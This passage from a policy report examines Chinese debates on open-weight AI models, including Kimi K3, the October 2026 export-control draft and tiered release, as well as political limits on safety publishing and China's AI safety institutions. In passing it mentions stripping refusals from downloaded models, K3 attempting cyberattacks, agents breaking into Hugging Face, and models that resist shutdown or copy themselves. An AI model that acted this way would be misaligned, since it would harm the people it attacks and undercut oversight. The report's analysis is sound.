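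Gu Lingyun, who defended open weights on grounds of sovereignty, also worried that nobody can recall them after release. Once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator knows where the copies are. If testers find a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer of a closed model can restrict it for every customer that day, but people who want that ability from an open model will keep the old version even if the developer publishes a safer one.

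Open weights also make misuse easier. A criminal who uses a closed model has to get past its safeguards repeatedly and may lose the account. With an open model, one skilled person can remove the safeguards once and share the result with people who could not have done it themselves. Huang Li, whose research has support from a major state social science fund, therefore wants a "negative list" of models that developers may not publish. It would cover any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems.

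These worries also appear outside China. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a European report, warns that nobody can contain a model after release and recommends releasing models openly only when there is credible evidence that developers can reduce the risks.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day it replaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for web interface coding, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). No Chinese model had led that ranking before. Scientific American reported that Moonshot soon stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to meet demand. On 27 July Moonshot uploaded the weights, which let other companies run the model too.

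At WAIC the day after the launch, Xi told the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Some observers took this as a full endorsement of open weights, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks they read too much into one line. The first of Xi's four views on AI was about openness, but the second was about risk awareness and control, and he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. His phrase "open source and openness" also dates back to a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and security and has not yet decided how to balance them.

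The timing supports the view that Beijing tolerated this release. Moonshot had announced that the weights were coming, and officials had ten days after Xi's speech to stop the upload. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised China still allowed the release of such a capable open-weight model.

Outside tests found that K3's safeguards were poor and did not stop the model from trying to develop exploits or carry out cyberattacks. However, an American and British government analysis, which Webster quotes, rated the offensive cyber abilities of the top Chinese models as significantly behind those of the best American ones. A downloader gains little by removing safeguards that already fail, so publishing K3's weights added less danger than publishing those of a well-protected model would have. But Moonshot also released the model without effective safeguards,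 which are one of the main things that could have justified publishing it.

In late October, Concordia AI's newsletter carried an item headed "Kimi curbs cyber offense". Moonshot, Kimi's developer, could not apply any changes to the copies people had downloaded in July.

A senior engineer at Zhipu (Z.AI) told Cheung and Wang there was little reason to worry, because most people lack the computing power to run such large models at a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which has enough, already has better models. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up half a byte, the weights alone fill 1.4 terabytes, so just loading the model would take 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

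The hardware K3 needs is a real obstacle for an amateur, but a criminal group can rent chips and needs to run the model only for its own use. The engineer's point also weakens the argument that open weights make AI more widely shared. If most attackers can't get the hardware to run K3, most universities in poor countries can't either. They would have to pay someone else to run it, much as they would pay for a closed model.

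### Tiered governance and staged release

Many Chinese scholars want to decide model by model. Zhang Huibin, Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan have all argued for tiered rules, and Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a specific version at the court's roundtable:

| Technology | Chen Bing's proposal |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Developers file with the regulator and may publish |
| Strategic and frontier | Export controls and a security assessment |
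| Core technology that affects national security | No open release in principle, or only a limited one under strict control |

By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining similar ideas to the general public.

The middle tier depends on good tests. The American think tank CNAS (2026) points out that without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, some judgements will be wrong, and a model that passes because of a badly set threshold then spreads worldwide. Because a regulator cannot reverse a mistaken approval as it can a mistaken refusal, there is good reason to set a stricter standard for publishing weights than for offering the same model online.

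Staged release reduces the harm from such mistakes. A developer might first give the model to selected testers, then offer it through its own servers, and publish the weights only after watching how people use it. Concordia AI reported in its 10 September newsletter that Z.AI chose a staged release for GLM-5.3. If the developer isn't prepared to cancel the last stage, the method only delays the danger by a few weeks, although even that gives companies some time to repair their software.

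The government had considered stronger measures. In early July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS notes that the options included barring public release. According to Cheung and Wang, officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

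### What the October export controls restrict

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and the others concern biomedicine and solar power. The official announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Ministry of Commerce, 2026), invited comments until 15 November.

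The restricted technologies would include AI models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Restricted models are treated differently depending on how they leave the country. The table is based on a commerce ministry spokesperson's explanation to CCTV and other state media.

| What a Chinese company wants to export | Treatment in the October draft |
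|---|---|
| Technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code | Prohibited |
| Technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities | Restricted, so the company needs a licence |
| A restricted model, installed locally for use abroad | Needs a licence |
| A restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| A restricted model whose weights the company publishes | Automatic licence |
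| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Access through an API, website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
| A lightweight version that runs on a user's own device | Outside the controls |

K3 exceeds the parameter threshold, but the controls don't cover it because its weights were public before October. The spokesperson told Xinhua that automatic licences would allow exports almost as soon as a company reports them. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get extra help with technology they need for shared projects.

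A registration requirement took effect immediately and applies until the final catalogue comes into force. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use, or let a foreign owner take control of it. They must name the recipient and the country, and describe the technology, its purpose and its expected price. Each company judges for itself whether its technology is on the list. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a state-linked account quoted in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

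These rules are much less strict than Chen's proposal. The ministry did not mention a safety test as a condition for an automatic licence, so a developer could presumably publish a very capable model after little more than paperwork. The parameter threshold is also a crude measure of danger, since a small model trained on virus data may help a bioterrorist more than a huge general-purpose one.

The draft makes much more sense as a way to stop foreign rivals from buying valuable technology while Chinese models keep spreading than as a measure mainly meant to prevent misuse. A company that installs a new 3-trillion-parameter model for one foreign bank needs an ordinary licence, while a company that gives the same model to the whole world gets an automatic one. Officials also cited safety, saying they want to keep AI under human control and stop malicious code from reaching people who would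 attack critical infrastructure. The outright ban on exporting that technology serves this aim directly.

In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not cutting off open models but is making clear that it can. Concordia AI also told its readers that the controls were not the end of open weights. Both are right about the draft, but an automatic licence is easier to tighten than no licence, because the ministry would already know who was exporting what and could add a safety test to the form.

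### Which benefits need downloadable weights

Most people who want to use AI need it to be cheap and good, and don't care whether they can download its weights. A teacher in Kenya can get the same help from a low-priced API as from K3's published weights, without buying the chips to run them. Downloadable models matter more to people who want to change them. A university can train an open model on a local language that large companies neglect, and smaller open models can run where internet connections are poor. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found that users liked DeepSeek's early models because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough, even where other models performed better.

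Published weights also help keep access cheap. Any company with enough chips can host an open model, so the developer can't raise the price much without losing customers to other hosts. The price of a closed model depends on its owner and on competition from other models.

Inspecting a model requires less openness than supporters of open weights suggest. Testers need the weights to look inside a model, but a developer can share these with several independent groups under contract without publishing them. Public release means the developer does not choose the testers, and it lets researchers with little money or few connections take part. But it makes a model safer only if many people inspect the model and somebody acts on what they find. Open weights also don't guarantee open testing. *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a podcast on open models from CISS, one of Tsinghua University's security centres,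 included a discussion of a "worrying turn toward closed benchmarks".

Open models have helped defenders in at least one case. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Caixin reported that an open model from Zhipu helped fix the vulnerabilities. A closed model might have worked too, but its owner could have blocked the repairs because they look a lot like attacks. Attackers can use open models just as freely, so the benefit to defenders depends on whether they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

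The argument about being cut off does depend on users having the weights. A hospital or ministry that runs its own copy can keep using the model if a foreign supplier withdraws, and it can keep its data at home. The China specialist Samm Sacks says in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that data safety depends more on who owns and runs the server than on who made the model. But the weights don't have to be public for a ministry to have them. It could keep a copy on its own computers under a private licence, and the developer would know who had it. Private licensing would give less protection to a small foreign company that no developer wants to deal with, or to a country under sanctions.

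The main benefits of public release are therefore that people the developer doesn't know can adapt the model and that companies can compete to host it. Both benefits are large for ordinary models, but if a model could help make a biological weapon, letting unknown people adapt it and many companies host it would be the problem.

### Do commercial and strategic interests explain the policy better?

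Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) estimates that training a leading open-weight model costs about $200 million, so sharing one for its own sake would be expensive. Li Zixuan of Zhipu said his company kept its main model closed in 2024, then opened it after DeepSeek's success showed that an open model could make a company famous and still bring in money. He also said that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's API, so Zhipu had to be open to enter the market.

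The shortage of chips also gives Chinese companies a reason to publish their weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. A company that can't serve all its potential users loses less by letting others host its model. Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers, who can adjust their hardware to a leading model without waiting for its developer.

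The differences between Chinese companies fit this explanation. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba, which has a huge cloud business, offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, and Webster thinks the reason was commercial. Start-ups with less computing power have been more open. The pattern has exceptions. Alibaba went back to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8, although it then followed Moonshot in asking outside hosts for a share of their revenue. A company's cloud business would matter less if concern for poorer countries were the main motive.

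The Chinese state has its own interests in open models. Zhang Huibin describes them as "using technology to carry rules", arguing that countries that adopt the models will also come to accept Chinese technical standards. Analysts on the Trivium China Podcast say the government weighs the competitiveness of Chinese models against cybersecurity and controllability.

Self-interest probably explains the policy better than the public arguments do, but the benefits are still real. A developer in Kenya benefits from a free Moonshot model regardless of what the company hoped to earn by releasing it. The motives matter more for predicting whether companies will keep releasing open models. Those that do so to win customers may stop once they have enough chips and a good reputation. Users abroad would then keep the old weights but get no new ones.

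### Webster's case against predicting a crackdown

In July 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent as models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.2 caught up with the frontier. Webster is sceptical. He argues that the government could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 but did not, so it evidently found their risks acceptable. He discusses four dangers or changes that might alter that judgement.

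He doubts that dissidents with open models will worry the party enough. Dissidents would need expensive hardware to run the best models and would still have to reach people through platforms that check users' identities and monitor what they write. The models have also had some political training.

Webster thinks a cyber threat could lead China to limit open models, but he sees no obvious level of capability that would force it to. China already considers itself very vulnerable to foreign hackers, and an attacker needs skill, money and computing power as well as a model. The United States has stronger models regardless of what China publishes. To justify limits, officials would have to believe that some other group wanted to attack China and lacked only a slightly better open model.

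A demonstration that AI can help create a new pathogen might frighten leaders more. Even then, they could let developers keep publishing model weights but order them to remove dangerous material from the training data or strengthen refusals. That response is plausible, but refusals are a poor safeguard for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can train it to stop refusing. Filtering the data is better, though TC260 has warned that a model can still retrieve dangerous documents while it answers.

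His last reason is that China is a "fast follower". If the leading Chinese models are about six months behind the American ones, American companies should encounter new dangers first, and Beijing would have time to block a release. This depends on those companies noticing a danger and telling others, which they may not do if it appears in a model they use only internally. The warning must also come before a Chinese company publishes a comparable model. Six months may be enough time today, but the gap shrinks as Chinese models catch up.

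The October draft largely matches what Webster wrote in August. Beijing tightened its control over exports but still made open release easy. Webster allows that a major incident could lead officials to stop the most advanced releases without restricting the rest, which is close to what Chen Bing proposed in May.

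## How political limits shape what is published, and how to read it

Chinese experts on AI risk work under a government that punishes some kinds of criticism, and foreign readers disagree about how much to trust what they publish. The China specialist Samm Sacks and scholars at the Carnegie Endowment think much of this work is sincere and overlaps with Western concerns. Writers at the China Media Project and elsewhere think that it mainly serves the Communist Party's control over information, and that its use of "safety" includes censorship.

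### The view that the concern is sincere

*China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found that AI safety had become a higher priority for Beijing, though it was still linked to geopolitical competition and technological progress. That summer, the party's Third Plenum had called for a system to supervise and regulate AI safety. Because the call appeared in a passage on public security and public safety, an expert interviewed by the China Media Project took it to mean protecting the public rather than policing content.

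In a November 2026 column for the Financial Times, Sacks acknowledges that party control and censorship are central to Chinese AI regulation, but she objects to people who see nothing else in it. Her main example is a CAC-linked report on frontier risks, published in September. The report covers attacks on energy, transport and health systems, as well as catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI. It recommends testing AI systems before deployment and monitoring them. She thinks a reader could easily mistake it for an American or European memo.

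Sacks also argues that some Chinese rules go further than Western ones. When she visited China in the summer of 2026, many technology companies told her they were worried about complying with new rules meant to stop companion chatbots from leading users to harm themselves. Some companies had withdrawn their AI agents from app stores. In September, the Supreme People's Court ruled that people who make or sell AI systems can be liable for injuries and damage. Censorship doesn't explain these measures well. Sacks thinks the party sometimes has to respond to public demands to stay in power, and notes that the leadership paid attention when taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's driverless cars.

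In November 2026, even the party's own theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the journal didn't call for slowing down.

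The technical work is harder to dismiss as politics. For example, Shanghai AI Lab tests whether models can copy themselves and publishes the results, even though such tests are of no use for censorship.

### The view that "safety" mainly means party control

Alex Colville of the China Media Project examines what companies must do before launching a product. Under a national standard that took effect in November 2025, developers are to test their models with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions at least once a month. A body that helped draft the standard also helped write sample questions, in which Taiwan's democratisation counts as "undermining national unity" and academic research or public art can count as terrorism or extremism.

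Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and responded that the government was working hard to preserve every ethnic group's culture. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes but added praise for the government's work. Colville concludes that China's first priority is political control. He also notes that some Western safety researchers count AI that helps authoritarian governments manipulate information as a catastrophic risk in itself.

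Remler (2026) puts this most bluntly in *Red Lines*, writing that China's AI governance framework is "not about safety in the Western sense" but an instrument of political control. He thinks Chinese officials leave terms such as "AI safety" undefined when addressing foreigners, which hides what the terms mean at home.

Lee has a more careful version. She thinks Americans argue about safety versus speed, while the main Chinese debate is about control versus speed. The Ministry of State Security and the CAC mostly favor control. The state planning agency and the industry ministry (MIIT) mostly favor speed. Both help carry out a plan for more than 70% of the relevant users to have AI agents and similar products by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Lee accepts that China also has people who work on frontier risks, including at Shanghai AI Lab, but thinks they have far less authority than either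 group. She also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control" of AI.

### What each view explains

Colville's evidence shows that political content comes first in the tests companies must pass, but not that a scientist who writes about self-replicating AI is insincere. Remler's claim is too broad, since TC260's framework also covers agents that exceed their permissions and models that resist shutdown, which are safety problems in any country.

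Chatbot refusals are also weaker evidence about China than they seem. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026) from Human Rights in China found that Kimi K3 would not evaluate Xi or explain what happened on 4 June 1989, though it readily evaluated Donald Trump. But the report also cites a study by Meta's Oversight Board of ten leading models, some from outside China. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries, compared with 14% for more permissive ones. A model can therefore pick up some of this caution without a Chinese regulator's involvement.

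Sacks's evidence has a different weakness, because a document can resemble a Western safety memo and still have little effect on what officials enforce. Her examples of court rulings and chatbot rules are stronger evidence because companies have to change their behaviour, but those rules deal with ordinary consumer harms, not loss of control.

The two views are also more compatible than they sound, because a party that wants to control everything has good reason to fear an AI that nobody controls. They differ most clearly over measures that would make AI safer but weaken the party, such as letting independent groups investigate how the police use AI and publish what they find. Wang (2026) writes in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that the government has steadily crushed independent organisations since 2012 and imprisoned human rights lawyers. On this point the evidence strongly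 favours the party-control view.

The sincere-concern view better explains why experts write about frontier risks, while the party-control view better explains which risks regulators enforce rules against and which subjects are missing from published work.

### Documented limits and inferred ones

The clearest documented limit is on criticism of state surveillance. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later warned that a national internet identity system would greatly expand the state's control over people's lives. Wang reports that the authorities quickly deleted her posts and suspended her account, and that state media attacked her. Censors have also removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative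 work.

People can discuss other problems with AI, such as job losses and scams, especially if they present them as matters of responsible governance. Human extinction also seems to be a fairly safe subject, since party newspapers and *Qiushi* have printed warnings about it. Writing about it is apparently less risky for a Chinese scholar than criticising a digital identity card.

Fear of censorship can also change a text before any censor reads it. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) translated a blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who wrote that AI might lead to communism or to a society where a few companies control most resources. He cut short his description of communism because he worried it would not get past the censors. The post went viral with the rest of his bleak forecast intact, so the limits still allow a good deal of pessimism.

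Business leaders have their own reasons to be careful. Wang notes that the authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while investigating its sale to Meta. She thinks founders learn from such cases to leave the big questions about AI to the state.

It is much harder to show how these pressures affect a particular think tank report. The table separates what is documented from what readers often infer.

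| Mechanism | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising ministry | CAICT belongs to MIIT, which promotes AI adoption | CAICT avoids conclusions that would slow adoption |
| Review and censorship | Censors delete articles on AI policy, and at least one researcher cut his own text | Reviewers remove passages on severe risks from official reports |
| Political language | Generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values", and TC260 made a phrase of Xi's a guiding principle | Writers would leave such language out if they could |
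| Forbidden subjects | The authorities silenced Lao after she criticised surveillance | Researchers at state institutes avoid the subject for the same reason |
| Military use | Beijing's 2025 arms control white paper discusses military AI in general terms | Experts avoid criticising the Chinese army's own systems |
| Echoing leaders | TC260 borrowed questions from a speech by Xi | Warnings about loss of control follow the leader's wishes more than the evidence |

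CAICT's managers probably approve its reports before publication, and the ministry may want to see sensitive ones, but this is a guess based on how the institution is organised. None of the censored texts Wang describes is a think tank report on frontier risk.

Military AI can be discussed publicly. In the white paper, the government calls for keeping weapons under human control, and State Security Minister Chen Yixin includes war among the risks of AI. But CAICT and TC260 write mostly about companies, users, criminals and hostile foreigners, and rarely treat the Chinese army or police as a source of risk. Lee finds little sign of support for restraint in the army's published doctrine.

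Timing can help to distinguish an independent opinion from a repetition of the official position. Gao Wen warned of human extinction in 2023, so he was not repeating what Xi said at WAIC in 2026. An official who gives the same warning after the *Qiushi* article provides weaker evidence of an independent opinion, because the warning is now safer to write.

### Five checks

Readers can learn a good deal about the influence of politics from public information. For example, CAICT's 58-page report of November 2025 leaves out CBRN risks.

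1. **Who supervised the text?** CAICT works for the industry ministry, so readers should expect it to favour risks that companies can fix while they continue to sell AI. This fits its interest in data leaks and coding models. It doesn't explain the silence on weapons, since the ministry gains little from hiding a danger that would affect few ordinary products.

2. **Do the Chinese and English versions match?** English readers know the CAICT report mainly through newsletters, so this check works better on other texts. The *Qiushi* phrase that became "intelligence explosion" in English (智能爆发) is one example. jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers understand it as a looser "intelligence burst", which sounds less like AI that rapidly improves itself. If a warning is much stronger in English, the authors or translators may have had foreign readers in mind.

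3. **What changed between editions?** CAICT had raised the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in December 2024. It left the subject out in November 2025, then mentioned biological and chemical weapons again in the report dated January 2026. These reports belong to different series, so the gap may not reflect a change of mind.

4. **What is absent?** An absence is informative only if the authors had a reason to include the subject. Here they did. In July 2025, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had explicitly warned at WAIC that people could misuse advanced AI for CBRN weapons, according to Concordia AI. Four months later his institute published a long survey of AI risks without them. AI Safety in China called this "surprising".

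5. **Do money and tests follow the words?** CAICT's tests of coding models are good evidence that it cares about cyberattacks. Neither its November report nor the examples that ChinAI gives from its 2026 tests include one for biological or chemical misuse. Budgets would be even better evidence, but they are seldom available.

The third check is also useful for company promises. In the 2024 safety commitments, companies promised to advance frontier safety research, and in the 2025 version they promised to prevent frontier risks. The new promise sounds stronger, but Concordia AI found that the 2025 text doesn't define those risks and no longer mentions agents or robots. This could make it easier for a company to claim that it had kept the new promise.

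Whether an institution keeps testing matters for the fifth check. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Jeffrey Ding revisited three Chinese safety benchmarks to see whether their makers had maintained them. He later called CAICT's benchmark the "clear standout" for regular updates. Those updates count in CAICT's favour, whatever one thinks of its priorities.

### Why did CAICT leave out CBRN risks?

There are at least five plausible explanations, and some of them could be true together.

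- **Somebody removed the subject.** A reviewer might have thought weapons too sensitive, or wanted to wait for the government's arms control white paper, which came out three days after CAICT's report. AI Safety in China suggests an innocent reason why that paper linked AI to chemical risks but not to biological or nuclear ones, which is that officials wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted.
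- **Weapons are other agencies' business.** CAICT may have left the subject to bodies that deal with arms control, public health or chemicals.
- **CAICT had no results to report.** It knows how to test code. Tests of whether a model helps someone make a virus need biologists and carefully protected questions, and CAICT has not reported any.
- **CAICT thought the risk was unlikely.** Its ranking gives low weight to severe harms that seem remote.
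- **Yu was speaking to a different audience.** He gave his warning at a session that included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and may have chosen a subject that foreign guests cared about.

A ban on discussing AI and weapons knowledge is unlikely. TC260 warned about the subject in September 2025, and experts at a conference organised by the CAC did so again in November. If CAICT's own reviewers had objected to it in principle, it probably would not have appeared in the January report. A temporary delay because of the white paper is still possible, but nobody has produced direct evidence of one.

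The different audience is not a good explanation on its own for the silence on weapons, since CAICT had already discussed them in its December 2024 report, which was in Chinese. Low likelihood doesn't explain it either, because CAICT also thought loss of control was unlikely but still graded it.

That leaves the lack of tests and the division of work between agencies as the most probable reasons. Both fit what CAICT published, a detailed account of coding models with almost nothing outside its expertise. If CAICT's next report on model safety includes biological tests, the earlier lack of tests will look like the right explanation. If CAICT runs such tests and withholds only those results, secrecy will look more likely, though there are also good safety reasons not to publish details that could help an attacker.

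### What the SemiAnalysis count shows

The American research firm SemiAnalysis applied a check similar to the fifth to Chinese companies. According to China Economic Review's summary of an October 2026 Reuters report, the firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun.

| Finding | Releases | Share |
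|---|---|---|
| Published safety result that matches a specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The 31 releases include the nine in the second row. Another 13 are in neither the first row nor the last, presumably because the companies published something about safety but no result that the researchers could match to a model.

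The count shows that outsiders can seldom check how safe a Chinese model was when it came out. Even among the 31 releases with test results, 22 got them only after launch. This is a serious problem for open-weight models, because people can download a model before they know how it performed. It also makes the companies' safety pledges hard to verify. In 2025, Concordia AI found that the companies' disclosures under the pledge were fairly generic.

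The other models may still have been tested. China Economic Review notes that companies could have run tests privately, and Lee cites a report that DeepSeek evaluates its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. The assessments the regulator requires from companies are also tests, though they probably deal more with political content than with biological weapons.

The count also does not measure how dangerous the models are. It gives a minor release from 2021 the same weight as a flagship model from 2026. If the 857 include many small models or variants of the same model, a low percentage is less alarming than it sounds. A separate figure for each company's most capable models since 2025 would be much more informative. The count ended too early to include Concordia AI's November assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

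The figures don't show that politics caused the silence, either. Companies everywhere have commercial reasons to hide bad results, and a start-up that releases models quickly may not want to pay for a careful report on each one. Lee does offer a political reason why severe risks get less attention. A Chinese developer can lose its business if its chatbot produces banned political content, so it worries about that first. This seems plausible, but testing it would require knowing how much companies spend on each kind of safety work.

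The summary of the count gives no comparable figure for American companies, so it can't show that Chinese companies are more secretive, although a reader might easily read it that way.

### Western funders and silences

Western assessments need similar checks. Remler wrote his report for the think tank CNAS with money from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation and major funder of AI safety work. CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control. The report is about threats to American national security, so readers should not expect Remler to weigh the benefits of Chinese models for poorer countries.

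The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, also has its own position. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several members of its grading panel share its concerns. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that even the companies with the best grades lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. The institute may grade harshly, but this finding is a useful warning against comparing Chinese companies with an imaginary Western standard.

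Western companies also influence what outside testers can publish. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's arrangements. Testers may publish freely about models that are already public, but those who test a model before release are bound by a confidentiality agreement and need OpenAI's approval to publish, and OpenAI may remove passages. OpenAI also has the final say over what appears in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Concordia AI's contract for DeepSeek V4 Pro compares well with these terms because it gave DeepSeek no veto over the findings.

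When somebody in the United States leaves out an awkward subject, others can raise it. The Future of Life Institute can criticise American companies for selling AI to armed forces, and Axios can tell its readers that the institute is an advocacy group, without the government's permission. Nobody inside China can safely scrutinise police surveillance in the same way. Readers have to rely largely on foreign or exiled groups such as HRIC, which campaign against the Chinese government's policies and have less access to the officials and engineers involved.

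## How far the reports influence Chinese policy

Outsiders can often see which Chinese expert lectured the leadership or chaired a standards group, but rarely what the expert advised or whether anyone followed the advice. People who worry about frontier risks clearly have much better access to officials than they had in 2024. There is less evidence that they have changed what the government requires of AI companies.

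| Route | What outsiders can see | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to ministries | Which institutes work for which ministry | Internal reports, and whether officials used them |
| Briefings to leaders | The lecturer, date and topic, and a summary of Xi's remarks | The lecture and the lecturer's proposals |
| Standards | Drafting bodies, group leaders and texts | Arguments among the drafters |
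| Industry pledges | The text and the companies that signed | Whether companies do what they promise |
| Pilot tests | Test categories and some anonymous results | Full results, and what regulators do with them |
| Draft laws by scholars | The drafts | Whether legislators read them |

The reports' influence on policy is best documented in standards. Their influence through advice to ministries is the hardest to trace but may well matter most, since CAICT works for the industry ministry (MIIT) year-round.

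### Briefings to the Politburo

Experts have their most visible chance to reach the top leaders at a Politburo study session, which lasts about two hours and is mostly a lecture. According to ChinaTalk, party staff choose the lecturer and work on the text for months, with up to three rehearsals, to fit the leader's priorities. An invitation is therefore weak evidence that the expert changed Xi Jinping's mind, because Xi may have agreed already. His closing remarks can still influence others. In 2021, for example, MIIT quoted a 2019 session in its guidance on blockchain.

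Zheng Nanning lectured at the April 2025 session on AI. The official summary, which CSET (2025) translated, mentions that he made suggestions for future work but doesn't list them.

On 30 January 2026 Yu Xiaohui, CAICT's president, lectured the Politburo on "future industries" such as quantum technology, nuclear fusion and robots. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) reproduces the official summary, in which Xi warns only of "related risks". About four months later the party journal *Qiushi* published the full speech as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi 2026). The full text shows that Xi, speaking after Yu's lecture, asked officials to prepare early for technology going out of control, ethical failures and misuse of data.

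Two months before this session, CAICT gave loss of control a medium-low priority, yet Xi named it first of the three. He was discussing future technologies in general, though, and Yu's proposals are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether Yu raised the subject.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's answer to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its founders launched it in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists eight founding institutions:

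- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under MIIT

Before the launch, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become the national institute. With a network, the government did not have to choose one of them. Singer and colleagues were most surprised to find CCID among the members, because it had done little on international AI policy. They suggest it may be there to speak for industrial development.

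Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is CnAISDA's main public advocate. Its other leading figures include Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Wei Kai of CAICT. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, gives it scientific standing. In 2024 he told an audience in Shanghai that humans would be "eliminated" by AI if they did nothing.

Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support, and AI Frontiers reported that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, publicly confirmed this. How the government supports or directs it is still unclear. Singer and colleagues think Beijing's main motive was probably to take part in global discussions. The name fits this view, since it puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

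CnAISDA's founding initiative also differs between English and Chinese. The English version called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version called only for early warning about such systems. A threshold is a much firmer commitment, because someone has to define it and can later check whether a model has crossed it.

CnAISDA started without its own staff, budget or research team, whereas the British institute had an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA doesn't test models itself, although some of its members do.

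CnAISDA was still active in July 2026, when it held a closed-door meeting during WAIC on how to test frontier AI and protect critical infrastructure. More than 70 people came, including members of delegations from the United States, Britain and India. Yao named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as the three main risks. He also presented new safety tests, but a Tsinghua team had developed them. The Tsinghua institute wrote in its notice about the meeting that CnAISDA represents China and will continue its research on evaluation. The notice mentioned no budget and no power to make companies submit their models.

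Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended WAIC, thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he describes a division of labour in which Shanghai AI Lab builds the technical tests while institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for and why. This is a fair account of who has the expertise, but a network of experts can't do a regulator's job unless one of its members can get access to models before release. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab has the legal authority to demand this access.

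### TC260's working group on AI safety

TC260 gives some of the same people a more direct route into policy. On 20 March 2026 it announced WG9, a working group on AI safety. A group that also dealt with quantum computing and other new technologies had previously handled most of this work.

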